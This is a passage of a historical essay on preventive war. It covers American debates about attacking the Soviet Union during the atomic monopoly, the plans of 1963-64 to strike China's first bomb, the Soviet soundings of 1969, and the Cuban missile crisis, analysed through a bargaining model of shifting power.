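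The other study, which the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group presented to Truman in January 1950, predicted that 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers would reach their targets and 50 to 70 per cent would return. It also predicted that the bombs would destroy between half and two-thirds of the industry near where they fell. Multiplying the share of bombers reaching their targets by the share of industry destroyed implies that the offensive would destroy about 35 to 57 per cent of the targeted industry.

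The Soviet army gave Moscow a deterrent before it had a bomb, because the army could respond to an attack by occupying America's allies. Time's *Background For War* (1950) pointed out that Soviet leaders could abandon their ruined cities and govern from the capitals of western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb those capitals, invade the continent or leave the Soviet Union in possession of it. The magazine called preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense". It argued that the United States would have a better chance in 1953 if 60 good divisions were defending western Europe, even though the Soviet Union would have more bombs by then.

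In February 1955 the evaluation group estimated that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people and virtually wipe out the Soviet bloc's industry. But even with a much larger stockpile, the group could not promise that the attack would destroy the Soviet atomic force, and it doubted that the allies could hold central Europe for more than one or two months.

### Calls for an attack or an ultimatum

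Air force officers made many of the early calls to attack the Soviet Union. In 1946 a reporter asked General Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, how the country could defend itself once the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. He answered that the only defence was to "hit it before it starts". Students and staff at the Air War College concluded in June 1948 that the country could ultimately be secure only if it took military action before the Soviet Union developed such weapons. These officers had an interest in a strategy that would bring money to their service, but others agreed with them. Groves suggested in 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of the bomb.

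The idea of striking first also reached the White House through official channels. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that Congress redefine aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs marked these passages for the president's attention and left the decision to him. James Forrestal, the defense secretary, explained that the change would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

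Others wanted to use the monopoly to force an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts one common explanation, which is that the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should press Moscow to accept international control and threaten war if it refused. He hoped the threat would be enough. He later denied supporting preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that a country making such a threat had to be prepared to carry it out.

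The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a government adviser on nuclear weapons, went further. According to a Life magazine article published after his death in 1957, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark is secondhand, but it fits his belief that war with the Soviet Union was very likely.

The public debate was most heated in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded the South. On 25 August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", which he said would make Americans aggressors for peace. Days later Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a newspaper, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The air force removed Anderson from his post, and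 Truman reprimanded Matthews. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, sent Truman a plan to fight China from the air and sea and to bomb the Soviet Union if it joined in. Truman dismissed it as "Top Secret malarky".

Prominent officials also opposed preventive war. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, called it immoral and stupid. Henry Stimson, who had been war secretary when the United States bombed Hiroshima, thought the world would not tolerate it and that Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors.

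### How NSC 68 rejected war

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* in April 1950. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting. He believed the risk of war had become "considerably greater" since the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. He and his colleagues told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union would be able within four or five years to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack.

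Nitze's team compared four courses of action: continuing existing policies, withdrawing from the rest of the world, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world, and that democracies might be unable to mobilise fully until real fighting began. The team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

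NSC 68 rejected preventive war partly because it accepted the military findings that an atomic attack would not force a surrender and that the Soviet Union could probably still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Responsibility for a surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and many people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just. Even victory would do little to settle the contest of ideas. But the paper allowed a preemptive attack if a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin, and in that case it wanted American forces to strike before the Soviet blow landed if they could.

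Nitze's team shared the fear of the advocates of preventive war that American power was declining. They expected the danger to become acute in about 1954 and wanted to delay it by rearming. A declining state can do this if it has spare resources. The United States was then spending only about 6 per cent of its output on its armed forces, so it had far more room to rearm than Japan had in 1941.

### Eisenhower's reflections

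The Korean War led to funding for the build-up. In 1952 the Soviet Union had an estimated 50 atomic bombs, about one for every 20 American weapons, and its bombers had too short a range to reach most of the United States and return. This gave the United States a new opportunity just as Eisenhower took office, and officials could see it would not last. In spring 1953 a steering committee proposed studying an ultimatum that would give Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. Eisenhower's senior advisers rejected the idea.

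In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. The air force warned the Joint Chiefs that the American position would soon become "militarily unmanageable". On 8 September, in the letter to Dulles about the cost of deterrence mentioned earlier, Eisenhower wrote that Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". That December, when Winston Churchill suggested that the allies might act before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as the United States, Eisenhower replied that logically the idea perhaps deserved consideration.

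In May 1954, an advisory group to the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a real threat to American territory. Eisenhower did not commit himself. In June, after Dulles warned that America's alliances might break up, the president asked whether the country should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He said he had raised the question before and had never meant it as a joke. Rauch's *Learning From Ike* notes that Eisenhower firmly opposed preventive war in his public statements that year. In January 1955, he approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and attempts to provoke a war.

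Historians disagree about how close Eisenhower came to such a decision. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that leaders' awareness of the shifting nuclear balance strongly influenced American policy. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work, he believed the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought. RAND used much of the same evidence but judged it almost certain that Eisenhower never came close to regarding preventive war as a reasonable option. Trachtenberg argues persuasively that preventive war was a respectable subject at the highest level. But Eisenhower's remarks were questions or conditional statements, and none led to a decision to prepare for such a war.

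### What the monopoly brought in Berlin and Korea

The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The United States was not ready to use its few bombs. In May Truman had told the Joint Chiefs to plan for a war without atomic weapons, and Forrestal did not tell them to resume atomic planning until late July. In September Truman assured Forrestal that he would use the bomb if necessary. The United States also sent B-29s to Britain, although the first ones could not carry atomic weapons.

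Western aircraft supplied West Berlin until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly for fear of atomic war. Stalin may also have expected the airlift to fail on its own in winter. Some historians have claimed that Forrestal and air force leaders urged Truman during the blockade to start a preventive war, but RAND found no evidence for this.

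American nuclear superiority did not prevent war in Korea either. North Korea invaded with Soviet approval in June 1950, and China intervened that autumn although Truman had publicly warned that this could lead to a wider war. In November the director of the CIA, Walter Bedell Smith, asked how far the Soviets could push the United States before the Americans attacked "the problem at its heart, namely Moscow". At one point Truman privately considered sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum to end the war, but never sent one.

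The Eisenhower administration threatened to use atomic weapons against Chinese cities in Manchuria, and the two sides signed the Korean armistice in July 1953. This is the best example of a gain from nuclear superiority, but it is a weak one because Stalin had died in March, his successors wanted the war to end, and China was tired of its losses. Historians also doubt that Chinese leaders received a clear threat. American superiority may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, as Nitze's team believed, but there is little sign that Stalin planned one.

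### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs can explain American restraint only in the first few years, since by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand weapons and still did not attack. Even in those early years, secrecy kept most opponents of preventive war from learning how small the stockpile was, and some of the few people who did know were generals who wanted to attack anyway.

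Throughout the period, official studies kept confirming that the United States could face a long war in Europe. American leaders also had no idea what they would do after winning. Eisenhower said that occupying the defeated countries would be far beyond American resources, and once said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one.

Allied opposition made an attack both less popular and harder to carry out. Western Europeans expected to be the first victims of a war, and the United States needed their territory. Montgomery's briefing described a plan to move seven bomber groups and five bomb-assembly teams overseas at the start of a war. In July 1950 American officials asked the British whether the United States should attack the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War. They got no support and quickly dropped the idea.

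RAND considered moral objection the main obstacle to preventive war. In a 1954 Gallup poll, fewer than 14 per cent of Americans agreed that the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 75 per cent disagreed. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said that preventive war would violate every moral principle of the American people. Officials had reason to say such things in public whether or not they believed them, so their private statements are better evidence. In 1954 the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, protested to his colleagues that a proposal to provoke a war was contrary to the country's founding principles.

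Opponents of preventive war objected to starting a war, not to killing civilians with atomic bombs. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan. Cillessen (1997) found in *Embracing the Bomb* that air force leaders considered strategic bombing more humane than a long ground war and expected any future aggressor to bear responsibility for the bombing. Truman and Eisenhower were both willing to keep the option of striking first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

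Containment was an alternative to preventive war. The diplomat George Kennan had argued since 1946 that if the West patiently resisted Soviet expansion, the Soviet system would eventually weaken or change. VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) concluded that history had completely vindicated this policy. But Eisenhower could not know in 1953 whether containment would work, and his letter to Dulles shows he was not sure the country could afford to continue it for decades.

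The expected war in Europe is the most convincing single explanation for why the United States did not launch a preventive war, because it applied both when the country had ten bombs and when it had a thousand. Moral objections probably mattered most because they kept preventive war from becoming an ordinary policy option, so its supporters always had to argue for an exception.

### Whether the case refutes the theory of preventive war

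The case shows that a large, expected shift in power is not enough to cause war. This is compatible with Fearon's model once the costs of war are included. In the earlier example, fighting is worth nothing to the declining side if the war costs it 6 or more, so the rising side does not have to concede anything to prevent an attack. If losing western Europe was a cost that large, the model can explain why the United States did not attack and why Stalin could reject the Baruch Plan and blockade Berlin without an atomic bomb.

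The evidence that war would have taken a heavy toll does not depend on the outcome. The Harmon committee made its estimates before anyone knew that the rivalry would end peacefully, and most of its members came from services other than the air force, which had the most to gain from promising a quick victory. Without such evidence, a theory could explain any peace by assuming a high enough toll, which would make it impossible to test.

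The timing gives the theory mixed support. According to the theory, preventive war should have been most tempting when the United States could do great damage to the Soviet Union and suffer little in return, which was truer in 1952–54 than in 1946. Eisenhower's questions and the proposal of May 1954 fit this prediction, but many public calls for war came earlier, when American forces were least able to win one. The records also show that several leaders rejected preventive war on principle, rather than simply weighing its costs against a declining chance of victory.

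A state without a large army close to America's allies would have had less protection from preventive attack while it built its first bomb. In the early 1960s, under different conditions, American officials again considered such an attack, this time on China's nuclear programme.

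## Striking China's first bomb: the American and Soviet debates of the 1960s

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first, but began to withdraw its support in 1959 and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. China continued alone and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials considered attacking the programme before that test, and Soviet officials threatened to attack it five years later.

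### American plans and the approach to Moscow

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, said that Kennedy used to think aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that officials had drawn up plans for an attack, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed discussions of the idea as just talk.

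In February 1963 Paul Nitze, the main drafter of NSC 68, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The Chiefs' options included sabotage or invasion by Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic. He warned that China might break any promise it made under pressure, and that if the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. He thought Soviet cooperation could make China give in quickly.

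The Soviet Union was by then quarrelling openly with China, and a Pentagon paper proposed steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) includes the diary entry for 21 June 1963 in which Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded a remark about an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, since other communist parties would have objected to a plot with the United States against China.

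In September Chiang Ching-kuo, who ran Taiwan's security services and was the son of its leader, came to Washington to propose commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba two years earlier. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to study the idea together. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

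### Errors about the sites and the date

A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. The earlier nuclear powers had all started with plutonium, and American analysts assumed that China would too. When a U-2 spy plane photographed Baotou in March 1963, they mistook a uranium-processing plant there for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. China was building its plutonium reactor elsewhere, and it was still years from operating. Officials also thought that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it needed, but the plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

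Analysts admitted in July 1963 that "the gaps in our information remain substantial", according to the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*. Their forecasts of the first test kept changing. The air force's forecast in the table comes from Burr and Richelson's document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first test |
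|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | US intelligence agencies | most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 | US Air Force | possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | US intelligence agencies | early 1963 at the earliest, probably after 1963 |
| July 1963 | US intelligence agencies | early 1964 at the earliest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | US intelligence agencies | after the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientists | within six to eight months |

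China exploded its bomb the day after the last American forecast. By August, satellite photographs had shown a test tower at Lop Nur in western China, and Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, argued that nobody would build one unless a test was near. But most analysts trusted their calculation that the plant at Baotou could not yet have made enough plutonium for a bomb. Seaborg's staff learned that the bomb contained uranium only when they examined the radioactive debris.

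For an attacker, the mistake about Baotou was more serious than the mistakes about the date. Baotou was the target planners thought commandos might be able to destroy, but once Lanzhou had enriched uranium, destroying Baotou would probably not have prevented the first test.

### Robert Johnson's case against attacking

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the first thorough study of how much a Chinese bomb would change. In October 1963 he concluded that it would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia. American forces could devastate China, which could not reach the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry". Johnson therefore thought it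 very unlikely that China would use nuclear weapons first unless its territory was under serious attack. He expected the same problems as before, such as small border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries.

Johnson took the political effects more seriously. The bomb might frighten China's neighbours into accommodating it, and India or Japan might want bombs of their own. He recommended that the United States reassure its friends and keep enough conventional forces in the region to help them.

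In April 1964 he completed a second study, on ways of attacking the programme. An American air attack would take too many sorties to destroy the sites completely. Taiwan's air force could not destroy them alone, and the United States could not hide its help. There were no agents in China to carry out sabotage. A team of 100 men dropped from Taiwan could badly damage a site but not destroy it.

Johnson thought that even a successful attack would delay China's program by only four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He concluded that the threat did not justify high military risks or great political damage, although he would have reconsidered if China had committed major aggression. In terms of Fearon's model, he expected the power shift to be small and thought that force could only postpone it.

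Some officials thought Johnson was too relaxed. Bundy complained that a summary of his views "defused the issue too much". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on another memo, about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson could not tell whether he meant an attack or more analysis. George Rathjens of the arms control agency objected that the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities, so even a tiny arsenal would matter. This was a strong argument about the long run, but in 1964 China was years away from being able to hit an American city. Rathjens also thought Johnson had underestimated how much an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs.

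### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They decided it was better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, and they wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action. Kennedy's successor, President Lyndon Johnson, agreed the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

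The president was running for election as the candidate of peace, which gave him a reason to avoid an attack that autumn. But after he won, he still avoided steps that might bring China into the Vietnam War, so the election was probably not decisive. Burr and Richelson consider his aversion to any war with China the most important reason. How much he knew of Robert Johnson's work is uncertain, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk had sent him a short summary that spring.

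### The Ussuri clashes and the Soviet soundings

By 1969 China had a few usable nuclear weapons but no secure second-strike capability. The CIA credited it with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a capable attacker might destroy in a first strike.

On 2 March about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden overnight on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, ambushed a Soviet border patrol. The two sides fought a larger battle there on 15 March, in which the Soviet army fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Gerson (2010) concluded in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant to deter the Soviet Union, which had been reinforcing the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw the ambush only as aggression. The historian Lüthi thought that China aimed more narrowly to reassert its claim to the island, and doubted that any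 of the three powers had a planned policy towards the others that year.

Moscow offered talks and made threats at the same time. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio reminded Chinese listeners of the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

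Five days later, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection by Burr (2001), includes Stearman's record of the conversation. Moscow also sounded out the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking foreign communists about such an attack.

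### China's evacuation and nuclear alert

Chinese leaders had dismissed the Soviet threats in March as an empty show of strength, but they took the soundings seriously. Within a day of Helms's remarks they ordered mobilisation in the border regions and began preparing to evacuate cities. On 11 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met Kosygin at Beijing airport and warned him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and would "fight to the bitter end". The two countries soon agreed to hold border talks in Beijing on 20 October.

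The agreement made some Chinese leaders more afraid. They noticed that Kosygin had not explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike, and suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They expected the attack on 1 October, China's national day, and when nothing happened, they expected it on the eve of the talks. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October so that one bomb could not kill them all. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear missiles on alert without first getting Mao's approval. It is the only known time that China has put its nuclear missiles on alert. Lin's order even covered a type of missile not yet in service.

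The Soviet plane brought negotiators, and the talks went ahead. CIA analysts thought that China had "flinched", because it had dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. The analysts expected no settlement, but the talks gave both governments a way out of the crisis. The Soviet threats had worked, but they had also caused an alert that Moscow had probably not intended.

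### The American response in 1969

American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told President Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, did not think Soviet officials would ask such a question lightly. One of his aides, William Hyland, wrote that a limited war would not be a disaster for the United States and might be a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic advisers to the State Department warned that a strike would inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao.

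The administration chose to stay neutral in public, while Kissinger looked for ways to lean towards China. In 2010 a Chinese magazine claimed that Nixon had threatened to attack more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if the Soviet Union struck China. Gerson found no support for this claim in the available archives. An American planning group had recommended only that US forces go on higher alert if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China.

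### Why neither state attacked

Chen and Wilson, in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, wrote that the clashes brought China and the Soviet Union to the brink of a general war. Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, but some that they thought about a conventional one. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the defence minister wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, while a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected that China would fight on. Davydov's question was probably meant mainly to frighten China into talks, but this is uncertain without fuller Soviet records.

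China's army was a stronger deterrent than its missiles. It had about 59 divisions near the border and could threaten Vladivostok and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Soviet leaders feared that a raid on a few nuclear sites would lead to an endless war against a huge population. Before 1955, Soviet troops in Europe had helped protect the Soviet Union from an American attack in the same way. Soviet planners also could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, so they faced a small risk of nuclear retaliation.

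The United States had less to fear from Chinese retaliation in 1964 than the Soviet Union did in 1969, but it also had less reason to attack. It was not in a crisis with China over the programme, and officials had time to ask whether the bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. In 1969 fear grew within weeks, and Chinese leaders acted on weak evidence. The comparison suggests that the crisis was more dangerous than the expected shift in power, even though that shift had led to years of planning for an attack. But the slow change in power mattered in 1969 too, since the crisis made Soviet threats against the programme believable partly because China's force was still vulnerable.

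### What China did with its bomb

On the day of its first test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not begin a campaign of conquest, and Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious nuclear power proved much more accurate than Kennedy's fears. The main evidence against Johnson's forecast is the ambush of 1969, when China, a new nuclear power, attacked the much stronger Soviet Union. But Gerson found that China's nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the decision to attack.

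Officials also overestimated how quickly a first test would lead to a usable force. In 1965 US naval intelligence predicted that China would be able to launch missiles from submarines within a few years. Nitze, by then navy secretary, joined other navy officials in proposing to sink the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Its missile force in 1969 had fewer than ten missiles. If an attack in 1964 had delayed the programme by the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected, it might only have postponed that small force until about 1974.

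The fear that other countries would follow China was better founded. Taiwan began a nuclear weapons programme in 1967, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications*, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. China's restraint does not show that its bomb would have been harmless in other circumstances. American forces remained in Asia to deter it, and the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against his opponents at home, occupied its leaders for part of this period.

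## The Cuban missile crisis and the war scare of 1983

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Neither leader wanted a war, and some of the most dangerous moments came when local commanders acted without orders. The crisis is therefore the best evidence for the claim that danger is concentrated in short confrontations, although it grew out of five years of rivalry over long-range missiles.

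### The missile gap and its reversal

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched Sputnik 1 and 2, the first artificial satellites. The CIA (1975) traced the "missile gap" controversy to the intelligence estimate that followed, in which analysts thought the Soviet missile effort might already be a crash programme. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than their own country. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 election campaign.

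Satellites gradually disproved it. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the first successful spy satellite mission to August 1960, but definitive proof that vast areas of Siberia held no ICBMs came only in late 1961. That September, the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The air force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963. He argued partly that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force, but Khrushchev had been bluffing.

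The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first but gained no lasting advantage from it. Its first model was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better one. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), by October 1962 they had about 42 ICBMs that could reach the United States, while the Americans had up to 182 ready to fire. The United States had about 26,400 nuclear weapons of all kinds, compared with the Soviet Union's 3,300. A Soviet general recalled that Khrushchev and his advisers thought they were behind by about 17 to 1 in strategic forces.

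Khrushchev could no longer hide the gap after October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the U.S. deputy defense secretary, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Meanwhile, the United States was stationing Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within easy reach of Soviet cities.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could threaten the United States from Cuba. It sent 36 warheads for R-12 missiles, which had a range of about 1,300 miles, and 24 for the longer-range R-14. The deployment would have given the Soviet Union about 102 warheads on land-based missiles that could hit the United States, up from about 42, years before new ICBMs could provide the same increase.

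Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, where the United States had backed a failed invasion by exiles in 1961. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a plan with both aims, to even out the balance of fear and to keep Cuba safe. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) puts more weight on Khrushchev's fear of an invasion and his resentment of American assertiveness in Europe. The shipment suggests that both aims mattered. Troops and short-range weapons would have been enough to inflict serious losses on an invading force, but the long-range missiles make more sense as a cheap way to correct the nuclear balance.

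The plan depended on secrecy. A Soviet general who knew little about missiles told Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would hide them. Radchenko and Zubok found that officers who surveyed the sites in July saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. The officers' warning apparently never reached Khrushchev.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought the missiles would make almost no difference to the strategic balance, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they would make a large one. Kennedy worried more about the political effect of accepting them after he had publicly warned Moscow not to send any.

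### The air strike and the quarantine

A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. Most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large one, and several generals pressed for an invasion. The missiles would soon be ready to fire, so the advisers felt they had only days to act. This gave them a preventive motive in the middle of a crisis, much as a state in theory may be tempted to attack just before its rival acquires a weapon.

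But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and nobody knew how the fighting would stop. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, recommended a strike on the missiles. He predicted that the Soviet Union would respond by destroying the American missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. When someone asked what would happen after that, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

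Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. He announced it on 22 October and warned that the United States would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union if any missile were fired from Cuba. The quarantine did not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back. American bombers went to the highest state of alert short of war and stayed there until 21 November.

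### The warheads Washington did not know about

US intelligence detected no nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*, 158 had arrived by the time the quarantine began. Soviet records collected by the National Security Archive (2013) show what the warheads were for.

| Weapon | Warheads | What the Americans believed or missed |
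|---|---|---|
| R-12 missiles | 36 | They photographed the missiles but never found the warheads |
| R-14 missiles | 24 | These warheads stayed aboard a ship in port |
| FKR cruise missiles | 80 | Analysts mistook the missiles for conventional coastal defences |
| Luna short-range rockets | 12 | Planners saw the launchers but discounted nuclear warheads |
| Il-28 bombers | 6 | They knew of the aircraft but not the bombs |

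The last three rows add up to 98 tactical weapons, which Soviet forces could have used against an American landing or the US naval base at Guantánamo. Moscow controlled the codes for the R-12 missiles, but commanders in Cuba could physically fire the tactical weapons.

Whether they had permission is disputed. In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, revealed a draft order that let them fire if the Americans attacked and they lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said he had given the same instruction orally. On 27 October Moscow categorically forbade the Soviet forces in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons without its approval. This order shows that Soviet leaders wanted to keep control of the weapons and feared losing it, but the forces might not have obeyed it once American troops were ashore.

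The discovery means that an invasion, which Kennedy's generals saw as a conventional operation with predictable losses, could well have become a nuclear battle on the first day.

### The U-2 and the submarine on 27 October

On the morning of 27 October a Soviet air-defence battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Local Soviet generals had given the order without asking Moscow, and Khrushchev learned from this that his own officers could start a war. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to attack an anti-aircraft site if a plane was shot down, but Kennedy held back, unable to tell whether Khrushchev had decided to escalate.

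That evening American destroyers forced the submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. They had dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, and did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In a talk published by the National Security Archive (2022), he recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells fired past the boat.

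Other officers said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalman and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. None of the officers who described the order saw the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov did not mention his part in it in his own talk. There is good evidence that Savitsky panicked, but it is uncertain how close he came to firing.

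### The deal and the second crisis in November

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy openly agreed not to invade. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would also be removed, provided that Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. Norris wrote that the Americans had planned to invade as early as that day if Khrushchev did not give a satisfactory answer.

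The secrecy made the bargain easier to reach. Khrushchev got a real concession, and Kennedy avoided seeming to abandon an ally under threat. Neither side could enforce the other's promise, but the exchange was small enough that cheating would not have given either a decisive advantage.

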